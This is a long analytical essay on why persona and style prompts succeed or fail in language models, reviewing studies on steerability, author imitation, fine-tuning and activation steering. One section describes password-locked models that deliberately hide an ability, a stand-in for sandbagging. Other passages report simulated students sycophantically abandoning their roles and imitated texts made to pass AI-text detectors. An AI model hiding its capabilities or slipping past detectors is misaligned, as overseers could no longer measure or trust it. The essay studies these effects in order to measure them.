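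Some evidence suggests that a more specific description matters. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils that trainee and working teachers use for practice. Each pupil had a profile of particular misconceptions, such as a wrong method of subtraction. Xu and colleagues took moments where a simulated pupil had shown knowledge it wasn't supposed to have, and put the teacher's question to several models again. The more capable models generally stayed within the profile better, the opposite of what Balog and Bakken found. A strong model may be good at making a mistake that the prompt spells out but bad at inventing suitable ones, though neither study tested this.

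In the subtraction task, GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile more often when it received some form of the preceding conversation (70% to 90% of cases) than when it received the question alone (61.7%). These cases had all gone wrong once already, so the figures overstate how often the model breaks the profile in general. The comparison still suggests that a model that keeps to a persona on a single question may not do so throughout a lesson.

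### Ignorance or disruption

A persona sometimes lowers a model's score. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School gave six models about 500 very hard questions, many of them in science, engineering and law. Telling the models to answer like a toddler reduced accuracy in four of them, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication. The other two did not show this drop, although a real toddler could only guess at such questions.

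The drop in accuracy alone can't show that the four models were pretending to know less than they did. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that even mentioning an irrelevant favourite colour can lower a model's accuracy. A toddler prompt might make a model write shorter answers, skip its usual reasoning or get the answer format wrong, all of which would lower its score without any simulation of a toddler's mind. The Wharton researchers also found that models given the wrong kind of expert role sometimes declined to answer, which arguably fits the role but isn't the same as answering wrongly. The models cited a lack of expertise, and in some cases they declined in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

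Matching the average score of the people being simulated isn't enough to show that a model is simulating them either. In Balog and Bakken's study, random guessing reproduced the spread of the pupils' scores better than any of the six models, even though guessing is not a simulation of a ten-year-old. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) requires a simulated student to avoid both expert shortcuts and random noise.

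The errors themselves are better evidence, because a model simulating an ignorant person should fail the questions that person would fail and pass the rest. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) compares several ways of simulating students on algebra questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. One rival method had the same error rate as the proposed method and scored almost the same on two measures. Only a measure of where the errors fell distinguished the two. Milička and colleagues had made a similar distinction by counting "drawer", the mistake real children make, separately from irrelevant answers such as "in the kitchen".

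A model that successfully simulates a student's misconception should also be more likely to change its answer when feedback corrects that misconception than when it doesn't. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving? (2026)* tests this by giving simulated students three kinds of feedback: a correction of their actual misconception, a correction of a different one, or only a statement that the answer was wrong. They switched to the right answer at similarly high rates in all three cases. The models seem to have dropped the role and worked out the answer after any sign of disapproval.

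A researcher who asks a model to answer physics questions as a toddler would also want a control persona, such as a dentist from Ohio, a separate count of refusals, and some questions that a toddler can answer, such as what noise a cow makes. If the model answers the cow question correctly and the physics questions incorrectly as a toddler, but answers both correctly as a dentist, it is probably simulating ignorance. If it also gets the cow question wrong as a toddler, the prompt has probably just disrupted the model.

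Instead of relying on pretence, Balog and Bakken built a simulator that first extracts a limited number of statements from the text and then answers from those alone, to imitate a young reader's limited working memory. This brought its scores significantly closer to the pupils'. But a model that gets a question wrong because it no longer has the relevant sentence isn't playing a weak reader, so the improvement provides little evidence about whether it could play one if asked.

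## Why a persona prompt can fail

A failed persona prompt is harder to interpret than a successful one. If the model still writes rhymed quatrains when prompted to be the Brooklyn poet, it may be refusing the part, or the prompt may have given too little detail. The model may lack the knowledge that such a poet would avoid rhyme. Its default toward rhyme may be too strong for the prompt to override, or it may be trying to avoid rhyme and failing. Each of these causes would take different evidence to identify.

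| Cause | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines the part, or complies once the prompt removes its reason for declining |
| Too little information | A fuller description, or samples of the style, bring the style out |
| Failure to recognise the style | Given two texts, the model can't pick the one that fits the persona |
| Default too strong to override | The model picks the right text but writes much the same way for every persona, while its base version does not |
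| Lack of skill | The writing changes in the right direction but contains mistakes, and revising reduces them |

Samples can mislead here, as with blank verse, because they both give the model information about the style and push it towards that style. To find out whether the model lacked the information, the researcher can ask it in a separate conversation how a poet in Brooklyn in 1855 might have written. If the answer mentions long unrhymed lines, the model already had the information.

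A persona prompt can also fail for several reasons at once. A model might have a strong habit of rhyming and also be poor at spotting the rhymes it has written.

### Following a principle and recognising it

Dierking and colleagues tested the recognition explanation directly in October 2026, though with cultural values instead of styles. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two answers, which represent opposite ends of one of six scales that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures. One question, for example, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, a choice that reflects how comfortable someone is with uncertainty.

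For each scale, they trained one copy of a model to choose the answers at one end and another copy to choose those at the other end. That made twelve training runs per model. The training prompts took no side and asked the model to answer from its normal perspective. Dierking and colleagues then tested the copies on 1,536 questions that they had kept out of training, including every question about work and family. Each question came in three versions:

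- The default version asked which of the two actions the model would take.
- The steering version added a principle, such as a preference for predictability, and ordered the model to follow it even against its own recommendation.
- The recognition version gave the same principle and asked which action fitted it better, explaining that this was not a question about the model's own preference.

The model had to answer A or B. Dierking and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the two letters, averaged over both orders of the options. They counted a question as steerable only if the model chose correctly under both opposing principles, and they scored recognition the same way.

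The researchers call it a "won't" failure when the model recognises the right answers but doesn't give them when instructed to, and a "can't" failure when it neither recognises nor gives them. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning. The default starts at 50% because the researchers trained one copy of the model towards each end of every scale.

| Llama 3.1, held-out questions | Chose the trained side by default | Followed both principles | Recognised both principles |
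|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After training towards one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition only | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The one-sided training made steering fail on about 99% of the questions. The model still recognised both principles on 11% of the questions, so at most 11% can be "won't" failures, and about nine in ten failures were "can't" failures. The results for work and family were almost the same as for the other topics, although the training included no questions about them.

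The study can exclude two of the five causes, too little information and explicit refusal. The same prompts had worked on 88% of the questions before training, so they contained enough information. A model about to decline would give little probability to the letters A and B, but six of the twelve trained copies still gave the two letters at least 80% of the probability, and these six followed both principles on at most 0.9% of questions. Dierking and colleagues use the word "refusal" for "won't" failures, but a model that recognises the right answer and picks the other one hasn't declined to answer. In the terms used here, its default was too strong to override.

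Steering can succeed despite a strong default. Dierking and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The trained side dominated the default almost completely at every training strength, so a researcher could not have told the models apart from their default answers alone. But recognition and steerability both stayed above 80% under the weakest setting and fell below 25% under the strongest.

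The reweighting formula doesn't predict the loss of steerability, because the training prompts never told the model to take a side. Training on these neutral prompts must have also weakened the model's response to steering prompts, because both use the same weights.

### Lost or blocked

Training on recognition alone restored steerability, which might mean that the one-sided training had only blocked an ability the model still had. Dierking and colleagues further trained the twelve trained copies of Llama on recognition questions, with the correct answers supplied and no steering prompts. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% after a few weight updates. The default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it, although it fell to 35% in one copy.

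Steerability returned quickly, and it also returned on the work and family questions, which neither round of training had included. Both results suggest that the ability was still there.

The recovery isn't proof, however, because recognition training also used hundreds of examples to teach each copy which answers fit which principle, on the same scale where the copy had failed. Recognition ended at 94%, well above the original 76%, so the training did more than restore what the model had before. Dierking and colleagues also point out that the recognition and steering prompts are worded similarly, so practice on one may carry over to the other.

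A stricter experiment would train recognition on a different scale. Suppose one-sided training has made a model choose individualist answers, and it no longer follows a collectivist principle. The researcher then trains it to recognise answers about uncertainty, such as the one about travel plans, and tests it on collectivism again. If it now follows the collectivist principle, it can't have learned how from answers about uncertainty, so the ability must have been blocked.

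The recognition test uses the same two answers as the steering test and the same choice between A and B. A model that picked the trained side's answer whatever the prompt asked would therefore score zero on both tests, even if it understood both principles. Some "can't" failures may be cases where the habit was strong enough to determine the model's answer to the recognition question as well.

Written answers avoid this problem. Dierking and colleagues removed the options and asked Llama to write a few sentences as though it had long held a given view. This instruction is close to a persona prompt. A judge model then rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 meant full agreement with the requested side.

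After 1,314 updates, the model could follow both principles on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions. But when it was instructed to write from the viewpoint that training had opposed, its answers averaged 4.89, still slightly on the requested side, compared with 6.28 before training. Training could hardly have erased the model's knowledge of that viewpoint, since the model could still argue for it.

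With the instruction, the average score was 5.12 at the end of training. Without it, the same models would have scored 1.91, because by then their answers strongly favoured the trained side. The instruction moved their answers by 3.2 points, compared with 2.3 points before training, when the default was neutral and the answers could move by only 3 points. By this measure, the instruction had as much effect as it did before training, but the default it had to overcome was much stronger.

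So "blocked" describes most of the failure better than "lost", at least for Llama. Training may also have done some real damage. When Dierking and colleagues used RLHF with a fairly weak reward ($\beta = 10$), the default hardly moved towards the trained side, but the written answers were less steerable (4.31) than under the strongest reward (5.38), which an overpowering default can't explain. The judge also rejected about 31% of the weakly rewarded models' answers as malformed, which suggests the training had made them worse at answering in general.

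A smaller experiment is further evidence that steering may not require recognition. Dierking and colleagues repeated the supervised fine-tuning with survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree.

| Political survey questions | Followed both groups' positions | Recognised both groups' positions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 13% |
| After training towards one group | 31% | 33% |
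| After further training on recognition only | 66% | 64% |

Before training, the model followed both groups' positions on at least a third of the questions without recognising them by this test. One-sided training then lowered steerability but raised recognition. Neither result should have occurred if steering depended on recognition as the test measures it. A model can evidently have the relevant knowledge and still fail the recognition test.

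### A recognition test for poems

These experiments are about values, so extending their results to style is an inference. It is plausible because both kinds of training reward one sort of answer and leave others unused. But choosing between two finished answers doesn't require the skill to write in a particular style. Dierking and colleagues also trained each copy much more single-mindedly than a developer would train a commercial assistant, and they ran each configuration only once. They say their setup isn't meant to describe deployed models.

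The method transfers more easily than the results. A researcher could show the model two poems about a ferry crossing, one rhymed and one unrhymed, and ask which the Brooklyn poet would have written. She would show the poems in both orders, then repeat the question with a persona who should prefer the rhymed poem, such as a hymn writer. Without the second persona, she could mistake a model that always chooses unrhymed poems for one that recognises the poet's style.

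The two poems should have lines of similar length and deal with similar details, or the model could choose correctly without detecting rhyme. The researcher should also ask the model directly which poem rhymes, because language models are poor at marking rhymes. A model may choose the wrong poem because it can't tell which one rhymes, even if it has learned exactly what the poet would have wanted.

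If the model passes these tests but still writes rhymed quatrains for the Brooklyn poet, either its default is too strong or it lacks the skill. Regular quatrains for every persona suggest a strong default, while longer lines with stray rhymes suggest a lack of skill. A further check is to ask the model to find and replace the rhymes in its own draft. If the revised poem has no rhymes and still makes sense, the model had enough skill to avoid them.

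Gemini Pro rhymed almost as often when Heuser asked for unrhymed verse as it did by default, so it would have been a good candidate for this test.

### Examples that no longer steer

Dierking and colleagues trained their own one-sided models. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 to study whether ordinary post-training also makes models harder to steer.

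Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two uses of examples in a prompt. Some examples show a model which task to do, when it has already learned that task in training, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Others give it information it couldn't have learned in training, such as how a particular person answers survey questions. They call the ability to use the second kind in-context steerability. To measure it, they collected more than 90 tasks, many of which involve predicting an individual's next answer from previous ones. A model does badly at these if it gives its usual answer regardless of the person.

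In 76 comparisons between a base model and its tuned version on tasks with a fixed set of answers, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35, made no significant difference in 33 and raised accuracy in only 7. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches.

Ordinary capability tests gave a different result. Across 24 comparisons under the same procedure, tuning raised accuracy in 8, made no significant difference in 13 and lowered it in 2. The tuned models could still learn from examples when the examples pointed to a single correct answer.

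The base and tuned models received the same examples, so a lack of information can't explain the difference between them. The design also makes a general inability to use examples unlikely. Prompt format probably isn't the cause either, since Sorensen and colleagues tried three formats with each tuned model and reported results from the best one. They did not test recognition or count refusals separately, so a few of the wrong answers could be refusals.

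One explanation suggested in the paper is that tuning gives models expectations too strong for the examples to override. The results on one task fit this explanation well. Given a description and earlier answers from a respondent to the World Values Survey, the base version of Gemma predicted the next answer correctly 42.1% of the time and the tuned version 40.4%. But the tuned version typically gave the person's real answer much less probability. The average loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability of the real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%.

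The tuned model's first choice was right nearly as often as before tuning, but it gave the alternatives almost no probability. If its first choice was wrong for a particular person, sampling it many times in a persona test would rarely produce that person's answer, whereas the base model would still produce it fairly often.

On free-text tasks, the tuned models gave less probability to the human-written texts in 117 of 144 comparisons and more in 2. This is relevant to style because a person's wording is part of what the model has to predict. But it isn't a direct test of style, since a text can also get low probability because its subject is unexpected.

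Sorensen and colleagues then trained the base models on tasks of this kind. The trained models usually matched the base models' steerability on new tasks and sometimes exceeded it, so fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model less steerable. But because this training started from the base models, it can't show whether the instruction-tuned versions had lost the ability or only stopped using it.

### Imitating ordinary writers

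A famous writer's name may be enough for a model to imitate a style it learned in training, but a prompt for an unknown blogger has to supply the style. *Catch Me If You Can?* tested whether writing samples can supply it, using emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts by 400 people.

For each test text, each model received a summary and five other texts by the same person, and had to write a new version in that person's style. For comparison, four of the six models also wrote from the summary alone. The researchers trained classifiers on the real texts to identify the likely author, and counted a success if the right person was among the top five predictions. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

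| Type of text | Real texts | GPT-4o, summary only | GPT-4o, summary and five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94.9% | 83.9% | 86.6% |
| Emails | 79.8% | 28.6% | 59.7% |
| Blogs | 95.5% | 17.2% | 39.4% |
| Forum posts | 89.7% | 18.8% | 27.1% |

The high figures for news are weak evidence of style imitation, because journalists write about different subjects and the classifiers could identify the author of most articles even when GPT-4o had seen none of that author's work. The improvement from the middle column to the last is better evidence. Samples helped considerably with emails and blogs, but the blog imitations remained far from the real posts.

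Increasing the number of samples from two to ten changed the results very little, but the choice of samples mattered more. When the samples were on the same topic as the new text, attribution of emails fell from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models. The researchers suspect that samples on a single topic show too little of a writer's range.

When the prompt used samples of about the same length as the target text instead of random samples, GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, judged 51.5% of the imitated forum posts to be human, up from 10.9%. The models could evidently produce posts that passed the detector far more often than the first prompt suggested. But the classifiers identified the right author about as often as before (35.6%, against 35.4%), so the posts had not become more like the particular person's writing.

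Another measure gave a different result from the classifiers. The researchers used countable features of vocabulary and grammar to build a profile of each author, then checked whether a text was closer to the profile of its real or imitated author than to other authors' profiles. The blog imitations passed 82.7% of the time, about the same as real posts (81.9%, on a larger set). On average, though, they were further from the author's profile than real posts. The models had apparently picked up enough of each blogger's habits to distinguish the imitations from other bloggers' writing, but mixed in habits of their own.

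The study rules out refusal as the cause, because the models wrote the texts and kept to the summaries. It doesn't fully rule out a lack of information. The number of samples doesn't seem to be the limit, since ten worked no better than two, but a model can have all the relevant text and still not recognize what makes it distinctive. The study did not test for this. It also had no base models for comparison, so it can't distinguish a strong default from a lack of skill. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

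*Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (Kim and Jurgens, 2026) provides some evidence that models overlook features in the samples. Kim and Jurgens began with a program that turns a text into a list of numbers describing its style, and trained a second program to turn those numbers into instructions such as "Use short, punchy words". To train it, they had language models write 1.8 million answers to questions from sites such as Reddit, following combinations drawn from 1,010 stylistic instructions.

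They then applied the method to answers by real people. A model given the recovered instructions, which described a few features of the human style, came closer to that style than one prompted with the human text itself, reducing the distance between the two lists of numbers by 26.1%. One would expect this if the model could write in the style but failed to work out from the text which features to imitate.

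The comparison favours their method somewhat, because it measures success with the same kind of numbers that the instructions came from. A reader might not find the imitations 26% closer. The result also concerns answers to questions on public websites, and broad instructions such as "Use short, punchy words" may capture what human answers have in common better than how individuals differ. Still, the method gives researchers an easy check to run before concluding that a model lacks the skill. If the model fails with samples, they can describe the style in words and try again. If that also fails, fine-tuning on an author's books would test whether the model can learn what the prompts didn't bring out.

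### Admission essays

A demographic persona prompt can fail because it specifies who is writing without showing how that person writes. In *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2025) studied whom models write like in essays for undergraduate admission to a selective university, and whether a prompt can change this. Giving a model an applicant's demographic characteristics barely made its essays more like those written by applicants from that group.

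*Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) measured the starting point, which is how language models write by default. The researchers trained classifiers to predict facts about applicants from their essays, then applied the classifiers to essays the models had written by default. The last column gives a range because they tested several models.

| Predicted background | Share of real applicants | Share of model-written essays |
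|---|---|---|
| Parents attended college | About half | 74% to 90% |
| Attended a private school | About 15% | 60% to 95% |

By default, the models wrote more like applicants from privileged backgrounds, so a prompt that describes a student whose parents did not attend college has to counteract that tendency.

However, the classifiers can only sort essays into the groups they were trained on, so they must assign an essay to one group or the other even if it resembles neither. The predictions for school grades suggest that the models' essays may have been unlike those of any group of applicants. The classifiers judged that 85% of GPT-3.5's essays and 93% of Claude 3 Haiku's came from students with below-average grades. This fits poorly with the apparent privilege, and the researchers did not expect it.

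The demographic experiment can exclude only one of the five causes, refusal, because the models did write the essays. Too little information is a strong candidate. "The first in her family to attend college" describes millions of people who write in very different ways, and a professional novelist given only that description might not come any closer to the group's typical style. A model can also respond by writing about being the first in the family to attend college, which changes the essay's subject but leaves its sentences as polished as before.

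The model may also have failed to recognize the style. The researchers could test this by showing it pairs of real essays, one by a student whose parents attended college and one by a student whose parents did not, and asking which is which. The essays would have to leave out any mention of the parents. If people and trained classifiers can tell the essays apart but the model can't, it doesn't know the style it was prompted to use. If it can tell them apart, the researchers could add several essays by students from the group to the prompt. An improvement would suggest that the demographic description alone had been too vague. If the model's essays still didn't change, a strong default or a lack of skill would be more likely, and comparing the model with its base version would help decide between them.

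## Fine-tuning and activation changes as further tests

A researcher can't try every prompt, so even if all the ones she tries fail, another wording might still have worked. Fine-tuning is a stronger test because it changes the model's weights, which a prompt doesn't, and so can weaken the default behavior itself. For instance, fine-tuning worked on the invented model Birch after 20 prompts had mostly failed.

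Fine-tuning can also teach a model new abilities, so Birch may have learned to write unrhymed verse from its 200 training poems. Before describing fine-tuning as elicitation, a researcher needs some reason to think that the examples did not supply the ability.

Prompts have a milder version of the same problem. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, count a model as possessing an ability if it shows the ability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the ability. For translating French words into English, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not. Similarly, a training set may only signal which behaviour the researcher wants, or it may contain the knowledge the behaviour requires.

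### Models with a hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities in models on purpose, so that they knew in advance what a good test should find. The procedure had four steps:

1. They took a capable model and, for most tasks, trained it further to do the task well.
2. They trained a much weaker model to attempt the same task, which it did badly.
3. They trained the capable model to give its good answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the weak model's answers when it did not.
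4. They tried to get the good answers back without using the password.

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are now small and old models. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The target was the share of problems the model solved when given the password.

On the tasks with written answers, training on a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. One solved programming problem can't teach a model to solve hundreds of others, so the training must have released an ability the model already had.

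The exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations, but this is less training than it sounds. The right answer to a four-way multiple-choice question carries at most two bits of information, so the answers to 500 questions come to at most 125 bytes, which is less than a short computer program. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise suggest that a multiple-choice example is less informative, and easier to memorise, than a full written answer.

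Training also restored abilities that the demonstrations did not cover. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance on the other branches, and when a model had been locked on both mathematics and coding, demonstrations of one usually helped with the other. This is even better evidence that the model already had the ability than the small number of examples is, because solutions to algebra problems teach almost nothing about programming. However, training was not very effective when the demonstrations came from a subject outside the original lock, where the model was not hiding its ability.

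### When fine-tuning missed the ability

The experiments also produced some failures, and since the ability was always present, every one of them was a false negative.

On the task of explaining faulty code, training on reference explanations never raised the model's performance to its level with the password, no matter how many it received, but training on explanations in the style the model had learned to produce with the password did. Greenblatt and colleagues think the model couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. Similarly, a model might write good free verse in its own style but be unable to match Whitman's, and training it on Whitman would then understate what it can do. A researcher whose first training set fails should try unrhymed poems by other people, or the few unrhymed poems the model has already written.

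Poor-quality demonstrations also gave partial results. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from an older, weaker Llama model, it outperformed that Llama but often remained well short of its hidden ability, no matter how many answers they used.

The researchers then tried a method without demonstrations, called expert iteration. The model wrote 640 answers, a checker marked each as right or wrong, and the model trained on the best 64. They repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden performance on the two coding tasks but did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution. When the model had been trained to write random tokens without the password, the method failed completely because there were no good answers to reward.

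Rewards can reinforce a rare style only if the model sometimes produces it. A model that writes unrhymed verse 2% of the time will produce about 13 unrhymed poems in a batch of 640, which is enough to start from. If the rate is one in 10,000, the batch has about a 94% chance of containing none.

A real assistant's default may also be harder to undo than a password lock. The lock is a simple switch, and the researchers had usually just trained the model to do well at the locked task, which probably made the ability easy to recover. They checked part of this with very small models on an artificial task. Models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those that learned it afterwards, though they still needed few. So if Birch needs 200 poems where a locked model needs one, that doesn't prove it learned anything from them.

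As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on the weak model's answers, which were no better than what the locked models were already writing. Performance still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so apparently almost any extra training can weaken a default a little. A researcher who trains one copy of a model on free verse should therefore train another copy on the model's own rhymed poems, and subtract any change in the second copy from the change in the first.

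### Training on an author's books

The most striking evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's style comes from fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 excerpts from the author being imitated, a description of that author's style and a summary of the passage to be written. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt.

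For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on everything the author had published, except the passage that the human writers had to imitate. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had a model summarise each one, and trained GPT-4o to turn each summary back into its excerpt.

Readers then compared a human imitation with an AI one without knowing which was which. They chose the passage they thought was better written and, in a separate task, the one they thought was closer in style to the author's original, which they could see. The readers were the same 28 writers (who never judged their own work) and 516 college-educated members of the public.

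| Share of judgments in favour of the AI passage | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

These percentages are less dramatic than the paper's headline figures, which are odds ratios. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human passage, which in a two-way choice squares the ordinary odds. After fine-tuning, the trained writers preferred the AI passage for style 74% of the time, or about 2.85 times as often as the human one. Squaring 2.85 gives about 8.1, close to the reported odds ratio of 8.16. The column for prompted models applies this calculation in reverse.

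*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that the trained writers preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the models had only a prompt, and the AI text in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. The study is probably a further analysis of the same expert judgments rather than an independent replication, because it has the same 28 writers' programmes, 50 authors and numbers of passage pairs. The percentages are more extreme because three experts voted on each pair and the majority decided. If each of three independent experts prefers the human text 73.5% of the time, the majority will prefer it about 83% of the time.

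The two columns of the table aren't fully comparable, because the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone and covered 30. Comparing results for the same author removes part of this problem, and in that comparison fine-tuning raised the AI's success rate on style for 29 of the 30 authors.

Two commercial programs that detect AI-written text gave an even clearer result. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, while GPTZero flagged 91% and 0%. Neither flagged any of the human passages.

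### Released or taught

Fine-tuning shows that GPT-4o could learn to imitate these authors better than it did when prompted, but not whether it could already do so beforehand. The prompts alone might have suggested that it couldn't imitate them to an expert's satisfaction, because trained writers preferred the human attempt about seven times in ten even when GPT-4o had 20 excerpts and a description by literature students.

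There are good reasons to think that it could. The writers include Salman Rushdie, Margaret Atwood and others whose work, or long quotations from it, was very probably in GPT-4o's pretraining data. Fine-tuning also seems to have removed habits as much as it added knowledge, and a model can learn to drop a habit such as using clichés without training on a writer's complete works. Before fine-tuning, trained writers tended to dislike the passages that Pangram rated most likely to be AI-written, and the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of that effect. After fine-tuning it accounted for 1.3%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

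The amount of training text made no visible difference either. If the model had been learning each style from scratch, one might expect better imitations of authors with larger bodies of work. But this evidence is limited because none of the training sets was small. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the cost at $25 per million training tokens plus $3 for generating text, and the totals of $25 to $276 per author imply about 0.9 million to 11 million training tokens. If imitation stops improving somewhere below 0.9 million tokens, the results would show no benefit from more text whether the model was learning the style or only being reminded of it.

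The argument that fine-tuning teaches the model something new rests mostly on the amount of training text. Fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting on average, according to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, so the comparison changed both the method and the amount of information. The training set also included the rest of the book from which the test passage came. A model trained on the surrounding chapters has learned how the narrator talks about particular characters, which the human imitators could learn only from their 20 excerpts. Sawicki and colleagues' older GPT-3 model came much closer to Whitman after training on his poems than GPT-4 did with a long prompt, and that result is open to the same two interpretations.

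Both could be partly right. Fine-tuning may have uncovered an ability to write plain prose that the assistant's habits had hidden, and also taught the model a good deal about each author. That would explain why the detectors' results and the readers' judgments both changed. Experiments could separate the two effects.

The most useful control would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on books by 20 novelists other than George Saunders, then ask it for a Saunders passage using the original prompt and its 20 excerpts. If readers find the result as close to Saunders as the passage from a model trained on his books, those books weren't necessary and the ability was probably there already. If the detectors stop flagging the text but readers still don't find it much like Saunders, then training brought out plainer prose in general, and the resemblance to Saunders came from his own books.

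Even a gain that requires Saunders's books might be release, since the books could prompt the model to use what it learned about him in pretraining. A researcher could test this by removing every example of a recognisable feature of his writing from the fine-tuning data. For instance, she could remove all passages that contain dialogue and then ask the model to write some. If the characters sound right, the model must have learned how they talk before fine-tuning. The same reasoning applies to the mathematics demonstrations that unlocked programming.

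An unpublished writer, whose work no model can have read, would provide a baseline for how much fine-tuning teaches on its own. If fine-tuning on 100 of her pages improves a model's imitation of her as much as 100 pages of Atwood improve its imitation of Atwood, the pages can explain the whole gain without any earlier knowledge of Atwood. If the imitation of Atwood improves much faster, the difference is a fair estimate of what the model already knew about her writing.

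### Removing a direction from the activations

Another way to weaken a default is to change the model's activations while it writes, without training it. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* traced part of the assistant's polish to one direction in the activations, then removed that direction to test whether this would weaken the default.

To measure the polish, the researchers first gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings from essays, news, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, then compared continuations of similar length. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts as AI-written and only 9.2% of the base models' texts.

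All of these texts were machine-written, so Pangram was wrong about roughly nine in ten of those from base models. Its flags are a poor guide to who wrote a text, at least here, but a good measure of how much the text sounds like an assistant. Likewise, the 3% rate for models fine-tuned on novelists shows that their passages had lost the assistant's style. The evidence that they had gained the author's style comes from the readers' judgments.

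Part of the gap came from the prompts. The base models continued a document, while the post-trained models received a chat-format instruction that told them how to begin. When three pairs of models received the same plain text, the post-trained version was still flagged more often, by 31 points for Qwen 2.5, 51 for Llama 3.1 and 90 for Gemma 2. Post-training therefore explains a large part of the difference, though for Qwen a much smaller part than one would infer from the headline figure.

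To find the direction, the researchers recorded activations while each model wrote 25 texts. At a given layer, let $\mu_{\text{aligned}}$ be the post-trained model's average activation and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ the base model's. The direction is the difference between them, scaled to length 1:

$v = \dfrac{\mu_{\text{aligned}} - \mu_{\text{base}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{aligned}} - \mu_{\text{base}} \rVert}$

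They computed one such direction for every layer and kept the one whose removal lowered Pangram's rate most on the 25 prompts. Then, as the post-trained model wrote new texts, they replaced each activation $x$ throughout the network with

$x' = x - \alpha\,(x \cdot v)\,v$

The product $x \cdot v$ measures how far $x$ extends along the direction $v$. With $\alpha = 1$, the subtraction removes the component of $x$ along $v$ and leaves the component at right angles to $v$ unchanged. For example, if $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 0)$, then $x \cdot v = 3$ and $x' = (5, 0) - 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, -2.4)$, which has no component along $v$.

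The effect on 500 new prompts per model varied enormously.

| Post-trained model | Flagged by Pangram before | Change after removal, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | −98.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, five sizes from 1.5B to 32B | 97% to 99% | −74.9 to −95.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8% | −73.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.0% | −36.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 99.2% | −9.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 99.0% | −6.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.6% | −5.8 |

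The paper's text counts eight of the eleven models as falling by 73 to 98 points, but its own table has seven.

Tulu 3 is the most informative failure because it starts from the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B. Removal worked on Llama but had little effect on Tulu, so the difference must lie in the post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of Tulu's post-training, removal lowered the rate at which Pangram flagged its text by 12 to 59 points, depending on the type of text. After DPO, the next stage, removal lowered the rate by at most 12 points. The researchers take this to mean that supervised fine-tuning leaves the strongest removable signature. But Pangram still flagged the finished Tulu's text as assistant-like about 93% of the time after removal, so the later training had made the style harder to remove with one direction without weakening it.

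As a control, the researchers removed random directions from four of the models. The best of five random directions lowered Pangram's rate by at most 1.6 points, compared with 70 to 99 points for the chosen direction. This rules out the possibility that any interference would lower the rate, but it isn't a demanding comparison. Activations in models of this size have thousands of dimensions. With 4,000 dimensions, a random direction captures on average only 1/4,000 of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely disturbs the model. A harder test would be to remove a direction that the model uses for something else, such as the difference between formal and casual writing.

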